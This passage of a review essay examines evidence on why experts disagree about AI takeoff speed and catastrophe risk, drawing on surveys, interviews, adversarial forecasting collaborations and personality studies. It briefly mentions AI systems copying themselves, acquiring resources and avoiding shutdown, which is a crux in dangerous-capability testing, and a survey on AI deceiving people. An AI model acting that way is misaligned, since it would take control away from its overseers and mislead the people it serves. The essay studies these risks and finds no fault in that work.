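For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, this difference is a full point on the five-point scale, the distance from "neutral" to "agree". Few people would expect a passage that takes less than five minutes to read to change an expert's mind that much. Comparing the change in each person's ratings would be more sensitive if their answers are otherwise stable. For instance, if ratings before and after reading correlated at 0.8, the detectable difference would fall to a little over half a standard deviation. But a simple comparison of two passages would need about 390 people per passage to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small.

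Field also didn't measure whether the vivid scenario frightened anyone. One respondent, when asked what was wrong with their passage, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that vivid writing can put some experts off. Because the passages made different arguments, even a clear difference in their effects would not have shown that emotion was the cause.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade than experts. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed it with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people estimated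 the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster both before and after the event, and that their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Among people who had heard only a little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate. The share was 39% among those with moderate exposure and 22% among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Familiarity correlated at −0.38 with the size of the shift. The newcomers had not started with lower estimates than the others, so they didn't simply have more room to raise them.

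Knowledge may protect people from being swayed by a frightening talk, or the experts may have already heard all the arguments. There was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not the arguments are good.

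### Risk and benefit as experts and the public see them

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the German public's ratings of 71 possible AI developments with those of 119 AI researchers, most of them also in Germany. Its "value" rating, which measures how negative or positive people think a development would be, is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring feeling.

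The averages in the table are on a scale from −100 to +100.

| Measure | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Average risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Average benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Average value | −4.0 | −19.7 |
| Correlation of risk with benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Effect of risk on value (regression coefficient) | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Effect of benefit on value (regression coefficient) | 0.623 | 0.703 |
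| Correlation of likelihood with value | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Under the affect heuristic, people who rate AI's risks as high should strongly tend to rate its benefits as low. This pattern was much weaker among experts than among the public, so experts may rely less on a single feeling about AI. But the experts were also younger and mostly men, and the comparison doesn't adjust for age or gender.

The regression coefficients show how much value changes when risk or benefit rises by one point and the other stays the same. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for experts and about twice as much for the public. This could suggest that experts like AI more because they give risk less weight. The equations don't support that. With the constant term for each group included, they are:

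- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives a value of about −20, almost exactly what the public gave. Experts are more favorable to AI because they see less risk and more benefit in it. Differences in how the two groups weigh risk and benefit explain little of the gap.

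Experts who rated AI developments more positively also tended to think them more likely, a pattern not found among the public. If dread made AI progress seem more likely, the relationship would run the other way. Wishful thinking could produce this pattern, and so could experience, if researchers whose own projects went well came to like AI better and expect more of it. Chance may also have contributed, because each person rated only 15 developments, and someone who happened to get pleasant and plausible ones would give high ratings for both value and likelihood. Because the survey asked only what would happen within ten years, it can't show whether people who like AI also expect a faster takeoff.

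### Surveys that don't measure feeling

Some questions in the AI Impacts survey mention feelings but do not measure them. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserve, and they point out that a respondent might choose "extreme concern" because a scenario would be disastrous or because it is likely. They also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people feel most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Like answers to Field's question about when to build AGI, these could reflect a hope or a conclusion.

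AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so researchers could at least check whether pessimists expect a faster takeoff. Every respondent received the question about good and bad outcomes, and 282 also estimated how soon AI would become vastly better than humans. With that many people, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.17. But a probability of catastrophe is a forecast and doesn't measure dread, since a terrified researcher and a calm one can both answer 20%.

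A survey that doesn't ask directly about fear or include a personality questionnaire can't rule out an effect of feeling either. If fear led some researchers to expect a takeoff of two years, and led just as many others to avoid the thought and settle on 30 years, the median could be the same as if nobody were afraid. A percentage also doesn't show the reasoning behind it, which is why *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) relies on interviews with 25 leading researchers instead.

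## Interviews and structured debates on why experts disagree

Researchers have interviewed people who disagree about AI to learn their reasons, and have organized debates to see how well those reasons hold up against an opponent. They mainly asked about the path to automated AI research and the risk of catastrophe, but the answers also touched on takeoff speed.

### Company researchers and academics

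*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewers had invited 182, and these 25 agreed. Seven worked at what the interviewers called frontier companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at other technology companies, a startup or nonprofits.

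Most participants expected AI systems to progress from helping with code to running whole research projects. They disagreed about whether steady improvement would be enough to get there. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Former company researchers had mixed views.

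A clear path to automated research doesn't imply a fast takeoff. If r is below 1, AI could take over the research and progress would still slow down. In 16 of the interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of these doubters worked outside academia. There were also exceptions to the split between academics and company researchers. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a company researcher expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

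Much of the dispute was about research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. A company researcher, by contrast, said that models had recently learned to rank their own answers, and that once they did this well enough, human time would stop limiting progress. Better evidence could settle this point, and one participant suggested testing whether models can judge research ideas in a field they weren't trained on.

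Participants also offered four explanations for the split itself, and only some of these concern evidence.

The first was closeness to the technology. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember what the systems were like two and four years earlier, along with the arguments for doubting further progress that turned out to be false. Outsiders may soon see less of this evidence. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use. If they do, insiders and outsiders could reason equally well and still disagree. But former employees had seen much of the same evidence, and their mixed views suggest that it wasn't decisive, though they may have left because they already had doubts.

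Some company researchers mentioned that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. This selection could produce the whole split without anyone changing their mind. Skeptics pointed to commercial incentives, since companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Neither explanation shows who is right about AI. Participants were anonymous and had little to gain by exaggerating to an interviewer, though they may have come to believe what their employers tell investors.

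The last explanation was that academia rewards skepticism. A professor said that academics who don't criticize an idea appear not to know enough about it, and a PhD student said that colleagues might dismiss anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion as a crackpot. These threats to reputation are not evidence against an intelligence explosion, but academic skepticism also comes from decades of broken promises about AI, which are a legitimate reason for doubt.

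None of these explanations involves fear directly. The interviewers asked whether participants' colleagues were worried or excited, but they don't report whether the answers varied with expectations about speed. The participants who showed little concern about automated AI research were mostly academics, so academics, who were less sure of a clear path, also seem to have been less worried. The interviews can't show whether the doubts or the lack of worry came first.

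The groups were also small. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in eight. Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and they used Claude, an AI model, to sort the transcripts into categories. The interviews are better evidence of the explanations researchers give than of how many hold each view.

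### Premises behind opposed conclusions

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed arguments from almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, released from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's case into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third combined the results. The models labeled each premise as a factual claim about the present or past, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition, or an evaluation of what is good or bad.

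The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the models looked for contradictory premises and identified the root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on any other disagreement. For example, a disagreement about whether AI would cause a disaster after escaping human control might depend on a root disagreement about whether it will escape at all.

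| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Forecasts and causal claims made up about two fifths of the premises but about two thirds of the root disagreements, so guests were more likely to disagree about them than about other types of premise. The pattern differed in other debates. Forecasts alone accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements about AI and jobs, while evaluations accounted for about a third of disagreements about AI companions. The method can therefore detect a clash of values where there is one.

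Koçak and colleagues illustrate the debate over existential risk with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run. The researchers conclude that the two men disagree first about whether AI capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and that four of their other disagreements follow from this.

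Takeoff speed may not be at the center of the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, because their premises don't clearly conflict. LeCun assumes that superintelligence will emerge gradually. Yampolskiy assumes that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, which could happen at any pace. He also concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of such systems, which could be just as true after a slow takeoff.

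Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they worked from summaries the models had written, and their check didn't cover the later step of deciding where two speakers disagree. The models may therefore be better at identifying what a guest argued than at finding where two guests disagree.

The method also has trouble detecting the influence of feeling. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models supplied on the assumption that the speaker's argument was coherent. If a guest expected disaster mainly because the idea was frightening, the models would still have added a premise to make the conclusion follow. Koçak and colleagues accept that the reasoning people express may not be the reasoning that led to their opinions.

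The small share of evaluative disagreements is not evidence against an influence of dread either, because someone who dreads AI agrees with nearly everyone else that human extinction would be terrible. If dread distorts their thinking, it would do so by changing their forecasts and causal claims, which are what the guests disagreed about most.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. The 22 participants included 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute's researchers had run in 2022, all the skeptics had given AI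 less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organizers began recruiting them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, where the two tried to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

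The two groups hardly moved toward each other. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and 167 times at the end.

Much of this small movement seems to have come from the news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing response to AI from governments and the public that spring, when GPT-4 had just come out and prominent people had publicly called for caution. Nobody in the concerned group raised their estimate, so any fear they felt didn't stop them from accepting reassuring news.

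Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. At the end of the project, each group could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other group would have. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

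That omission may matter a great deal, because one concerned participant thought the two groups were calculating the risk differently. Skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If someone gives each step a 50% chance, the risk of extinction is about 6% when four things must go wrong and about 88% when three things must go right. Neither result depends on evidence about AI, and a forecaster could prefer one list to the other because of training, temperament or habit.

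### The search for a decisive question

The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's views on the risk of catastrophe. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

The best crux for bringing the skeptics and the concerned participants together was whether METR, or a similar organization, would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues measured its value by comparing each skeptic with each concerned participant. In the pair with the median result, the skeptic (alias Blake) put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and the concerned participant (alias Yael) put it at 22.9%.

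| Participant | Chance that the test finds these abilities | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A positive result would increase the gap between them to about 30 percentage points, and a negative one would reduce it to about 19. Both thought a negative result more likely, so on average they could expect the result to narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or 5% of their disagreement. Most of this would come from Yael becoming less worried, while Blake's view would hardly change.

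The second crux by the same measure was more directly about takeoff speed. It was whether, within a single month before 2030, the computing power needed to match the best performance in a major area of AI would fall to a hundredth. Both groups thought such a drop would probably mean that AI had found extraordinary ways to improve itself. The median concerned participant put the chance of the drop at about 15%, and the median skeptic put it at 2%. But if the drop didn't happen, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 25% to about 23%.

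Answers to one crux also suggest that quick reactions to frightening possibilities are unreliable. Participants considered a future in which AI systems kill large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these events would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the organizers asked again and recommended spending an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without the events. This fits the idea that people in a hurry depend more on feeling. But the second set of answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median of such a small group could easily have changed for other reasons.

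### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about its aftermath

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

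Anyone who expects powerful AI by 2100 and displacement in 2450 expects at least 350 years between them. This interval is the closest the project came to a forecast of takeoff speed, and the groups differed on it by centuries. But displacement means gaining power, which may take longer than gaining ability. Skeptics thought that AI might need advanced robots to control physical resources, that some important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that training data might run out. They also gave a median probability of 20.4% to powerful AI existing but not being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Some of the 405-year gap between the groups' displacement dates therefore reflects disagreement about society, as does the dispute between Kapoor and colleagues and those who believe in an intelligence explosion.

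The groups also differed less in their long-run pessimism than in their estimates for 2100. The organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being.

| Period | Concerned group's median | Skeptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
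| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.) A general belief that AI will end badly can't explain most of the disagreement, because the skeptics held a milder version of it, though they expected the bad outcomes much later. A disaster in the year 2800 probably arouses little dread, so the concerned group may still have been much more frightened, but nobody measured either group's fear.

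The answers to a question about economic growth are some evidence against the idea that one bad feeling caused all the forecasts. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, which is close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

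Six of the 11 concerned participants said rapid growth would lower their estimate of catastrophe, and five said it would raise it. One participant reasoned that if humanity got through a year of such growth, people must have learned to control very capable systems. Participants could therefore think fast AI progress likely without treating every sign of it as a bad sign, which one might not expect if dread were the reason they expected rapid growth.

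### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues ask how far rational argument shapes beliefs about AI risk, given that so much discussion changed so little. They mention worldviews that are hard to put into words as another possible influence, and personality as a possibility for later study. People who reason well from the same evidence can remain far apart if they start with different priors, the probabilities they hold before they consider it, so persistent disagreement does not show that evidence matters little.

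Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 25% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Both then learn something they consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, both should multiply their odds by ten. The first person's odds go from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. The second person's go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 76, even though they responded to the evidence in the same way.

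Consistency also limits how much skeptics can expect their estimates to change. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later holding an estimate above 1%, because that chance alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%. So the finding that no single question would, on average, greatly change the skeptics' estimates doesn't show that they were closed-minded.

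*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people with the same priors must agree once each knows the other's probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Persistent disagreement among experts therefore shows only that at least one of these conditions fails. Different priors would be enough to explain it, and it is unclear whether the experts share priors.

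Experts in other fields don't always change their minds in such projects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that scholars described a change of belief in about 34% of answers, described none in 24%, and said it was complicated in 41%. Many of those scholars had run experiments together, whereas the AI participants had mostly exchanged arguments, which gave them little new evidence about the future of AI.

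The groups must differ in how they interpret news as well as in their priors. If only their priors differed, each piece of news should multiply their odds by about the same amount. But if METR found the dangerous abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. A reasonable explanation is that the concerned group already thought such a result fairly likely and would be less surprised by it. Some of them also thought that finding the abilities in a test would mean the tests were working.

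It is harder to judge whether the priors themselves were reasonable. Skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither fact settles which is the better guide to AI. A person's temperament could affect which seems more natural, so even if different priors explain the disagreement, feelings may have influenced those priors.

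Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the institute's online summary discussed how to tell whether this starting point was principled or just convenient. One suggested checking whether the group's members trust such arguments on other subjects too. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the group had little choice but to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history is a poor guide, while a skeptic can point to the record.

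Another reply was that AI safety researchers have a reason to want to be right, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are. Superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. This is a plausible source of bias, but it better explains why safety researchers think their subject is important than why they expect a fast takeoff. Superforecasters also have a motive, since many built their reputations on trusting historical patterns over dramatic stories.

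Group loyalty might also matter. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. One of the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe, which would make no difference to the median skeptic. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants were treating a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Either explanation makes it hard for one group to persuade the other, because each would wait for its own experts to change their minds first.

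### Gut feelings and fear of the future

Some writers have asked how their own feelings should affect a forecast. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how worried people will feel when they can see advanced AI up close, and argues that they should already be that worried. The argument relies on the rule that a person's estimate today should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later.

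A forecaster can follow this rule and still predict which way their estimate will probably move, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. Suppose a forecaster at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance of moving to 5% and a 10% chance of moving to 55%. The average is still 10%, although the estimate will very probably fall. A forecaster breaks the rule by expecting to become more worried on average without becoming more worried now.

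Carlsmith was more skeptical of catastrophe by gut feeling than on reflection, and now gives the gut feeling less weight. This is the reverse of the usual suspicion that fear makes AI researchers exaggerate. An abstract danger may arouse too little fear until a machine that can hold a conversation makes it seem real. The fear may then grow even if the machine does only what forecasters predicted. Some of the conviction inside AI companies could arise this way, as people's feelings catch up with trends that outsiders can also read about.

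However, a stronger feeling isn't always a better guide. In the "Whip It" experiment, emotion made the dance feel closer without changing students' estimates of when it would begin. Carlsmith's rule also applies to good news, so someone who expects future AI systems to turn out dull and well behaved should worry a little less today.

*A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, warns that bringing feelings into line with beliefs can harm mental health. Its writer began to feel the certainty of death during the same period that previously abstract beliefs about AI took on emotional force. This objection concerns well-being, not whether the beliefs are true. But if taking a forecast to heart is painful, people have a reason to keep it abstract or look for grounds to reject it. That would make them underestimate the danger, and perhaps how quickly it could arrive.

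The economist Robin Hanson titled an essay *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, suggesting a different source for the feeling. If he is right, many people who say they are afraid of AI are really afraid of how different the future will be. A fast takeoff would then be frightening partly because it would pack so much change into a few years, even if humans stayed in control.

The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt that Hanson's idea describes the concerned group. Its members said they would worry less if AI systems failed to show particular dangerous abilities by 2030, or if researchers found a convincing way to align AI with human wishes. People who feared only a strange future would have less reason to be reassured by either. Researchers could test Hanson's idea more directly by asking the same experts how they feel about other large and rapid changes, such as a much longer human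 lifespan, and checking whether those who fear such changes also expect the fastest takeoff.

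## Personality and general pessimism

Fear of AI and forecasts about AI are hard to separate because each can cause the other. Personality is less affected by this problem, because a high estimate of r might frighten an expert but is unlikely to make a calm person a habitual worrier. So if habitual worriers expected a faster takeoff than other people, their forecasts would probably not be the cause. The studies below relate personality to attitudes toward AI, policy views and estimated probabilities of catastrophe, but not to takeoff speed.

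### Worriers and the public's view of AI

Most of these studies use the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits that psychologists derived from people's descriptions of themselves. The traits are openness (curiosity about new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions easily and strongly, comes closest to a gloomy temperament.

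Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 Arab participants for *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*. More neurotic people were more afraid of AI, and more agreeable people viewed it more favorably in both samples. People who felt in control of their own lives accepted AI more readily, which fits the idea that lack of control is part of dread. But personality had a weaker effect than the researchers expected. Their "fear" score also covered ethical concerns and perceived risks, so it mixed an emotion with opinions that a calm person might hold.

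*GAAIS-J*, a 2025 Japanese survey, found that openness and neuroticism were only weakly related to attitudes toward generative AI. Openness had a correlation of 0.302 with positive attitudes. Squaring that gives the share of variation it accounts for, about 9%. If a researcher picked two people at random, the more open one would have the more positive attitude about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if openness made no difference. Neuroticism had a correlation of 0.141 with negative attitudes, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, and the more neurotic of two people would have the more negative attitude about 55% of the time.

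Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors* also reports that, among 562 Arab and British participants, neurotic people saw AI more negatively. But *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits* reports that, among 253 Chinese medical students, the more neurotic ones had fewer negative attitudes (−0.26). In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) predicted that neurotic Americans would dislike AI more, but the predictors they report are agreeableness, age and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

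The Chinese students who scored high on openness had more positive attitudes toward AI (0.37) and also more negative ones (0.25). Perhaps curious people think more about AI and so find more to hope for and more to fear. A questionnaire with a single scale from good to bad would hide this, because the hopes and fears would partly cancel out.

Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain pessimism about AI either. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 543 people that measured a tendency to dwell on AI's benefits and ignore its dangers. The researchers expected risk-averse people to show less of this tendency, but it was nearly unrelated to risk aversion.

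These surveys measured attitudes. Another survey came closer to measuring forecasts by asking 325 people how plausible and how probable they found Nick Bostrom's scenarios in which an AI deceives people. Among those who said they knew something about machine learning, the answers were related to the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. These traits have more to do with manipulating people than with worrying. Participants may have judged what a clever machine would do partly by what they would do themselves. If so, personality can influence a forecast about AI without involving dread. However, the result applies to a subgroup, and it concerns whether an AI would deceive people, not how fast it would improve.

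### Impressions and measurements of experts

In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues remarked informally that the skeptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated a lot by email. They thought this might mean the skeptics were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to experience.

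The participants did not take a personality test. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who were used to answering long lists of questions on a schedule, so their habits may reflect practice rather than personality. A test might not have settled the matter, because with 11 people in each group, researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which would be very large for a personality trait.

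A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which summarizes the XPT, proposed a more detailed theory. About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Debating extinction with strangers is a more unusual way for a professor to spend time than for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The reader also suggested that neuroticism works like a general assumption that the world is dangerous. Such an assumption would have little effect on forecasts about next year's AI systems, for which there is plenty of data, but a large effect on forecasts about extinction by 2100. This could explain why the people most and least worried about AI agreed on most short-term questions.

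If the theory is right, temperament should also affect forecasts of takeoff speed, which are based on just as little data. But someone who assumes that the world is dangerous could expect the danger to develop over two years or over 30.

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The higher neuroticism would fit the theory that worriers are drawn to AI risk, but the comparison is weak because the general-population scores seem to have come only from Brazil. There is also contrary evidence from the effective altruism movement, which many alignment researchers belong to. Men in the movement who took a short personality test in 2018 scored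 lower on neuroticism than men in general.

AE Studio then tried to predict the researchers' opinions from their scores on personality, moral values and other scales, using a program that combines many simple decision rules. The predictions were significantly better than chance, so some relationship exists, though it could be weak. AE Studio gave two examples of which scores mattered most, and neither concerned fear. How much a person valued liberty best predicted whether they supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and self-control best predicted how promising they found research on controlling AI.

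The survey also measured general optimism, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist." Some people who led alignment organizations scored as extremely optimistic, so someone can evidently devote a career to preventing an AI disaster without being a pessimist by nature.

One reader who gave up on the survey because it was too long suspected that the respondents were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of them had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. But 18% of respondents said they led or helped lead an organization, a large enough share that those organizations may have been very small.

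The survey could provide limited evidence about expectations of takeoff speed. It asked researchers whether they expected artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, each within five years. Anyone who expected both must have expected superintelligence to follow quickly. AE Studio has published the anonymized answers, so others could check whether neurotic or pessimistic respondents were more likely to expect both. With 125 respondents, this analysis would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25, but it would probably miss one as small as the 0.141 between neuroticism and negative attitudes in the Japanese survey.

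### Gloom about asteroids

Forecasts of other disasters can also help test whether temperament affects forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants who gave higher odds to an AI disaster also tended to give higher odds to biological and nuclear disasters. This pattern may not reflect temperament, because AI might help someone build a biological weapon or start a nuclear war.

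Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, accepts this explanation for biological weapons but not for asteroids. XPT participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, a natural event such as an asteroid impact, a solar flare or a supervolcano would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The third of participants most worried about AI put it at 0.14%, while the third least worried put it at 0.01%. AI has no obvious influence on asteroids, so Clancy concludes that either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic.

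He suspects that the experts are too pessimistic, because a person who is too gloomy about catastrophes might well choose to study them and become an expert. He sees no similar reason for people who are too cheerful about catastrophes to enter forecasting tournaments and win them. Superforecasters who are too optimistic in general also lose points when their predictions fail, while experts may never get such a correction. The two groups had also exchanged arguments before giving their final forecasts, which makes it less likely that the experts knew about dangers the superforecasters had missed. For these and other reasons, he puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four.

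The first step of this argument is questionable because the 14-fold gap is between people who are more and less worried about AI, and each group could include both experts and superforecasters. Checking for the gap among superforecasters alone would be more informative. If it appears there, general pessimism isn't limited to experts.

The argument from feedback is also weaker for rare events than for ordinary ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of ten disasters whose true chance is 1%. There is a 90% chance that none of them will happen, in which case the forecaster will get an excellent score for estimates that were ten times too low. Cheerful people might even do well in tournaments because nothing terrible happens in most short periods, so a habit of expecting nothing terrible usually proves correct.

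Clancy also cites the finding that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower odds of extinction. The fifth of superforecasters who were most accurate at these predictions put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that those with lower estimates understood the opposing arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants are near 1%, that assumption would make someone at 1% better at predicting others' forecasts than someone at 30%, even if they understood the opposing arguments no better.

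A different reply is that people differ in how they use small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. People seem to be drawn to answers between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage. Two people who both consider a deadly asteroid negligible might write 0.1% and 0.01%, and nobody could tell from the numbers that they agreed. An institute staff member thought experts and superforecasters would be less prone to this than the public, but another reader answered that the effect on experts could be a hundred times smaller and still change their estimates enormously.

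The table gives some of the XPT's median forecasts for 2100, starting with the event that superforecasters thought most likely.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| A natural pathogen kills over 1% | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| AI kills over 10% | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
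| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The experts gave higher odds to everything, as one would expect from Clancy's argument. But the ratio between the groups' estimates tends to grow as the probabilities shrink, as it would if the groups use small numbers differently. Pessimism could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. Extinction requires several things to go wrong in turn, and if a pessimist doubles the probability of each of three steps, the final estimate is eight times as high.

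Asking the experts about rare but pleasant events could help distinguish pessimism from a general tendency to give unlikely events higher odds. If they gave higher odds to disasters but not to, say, an amateur discovering a comet next week, pessimism would be the better explanation.

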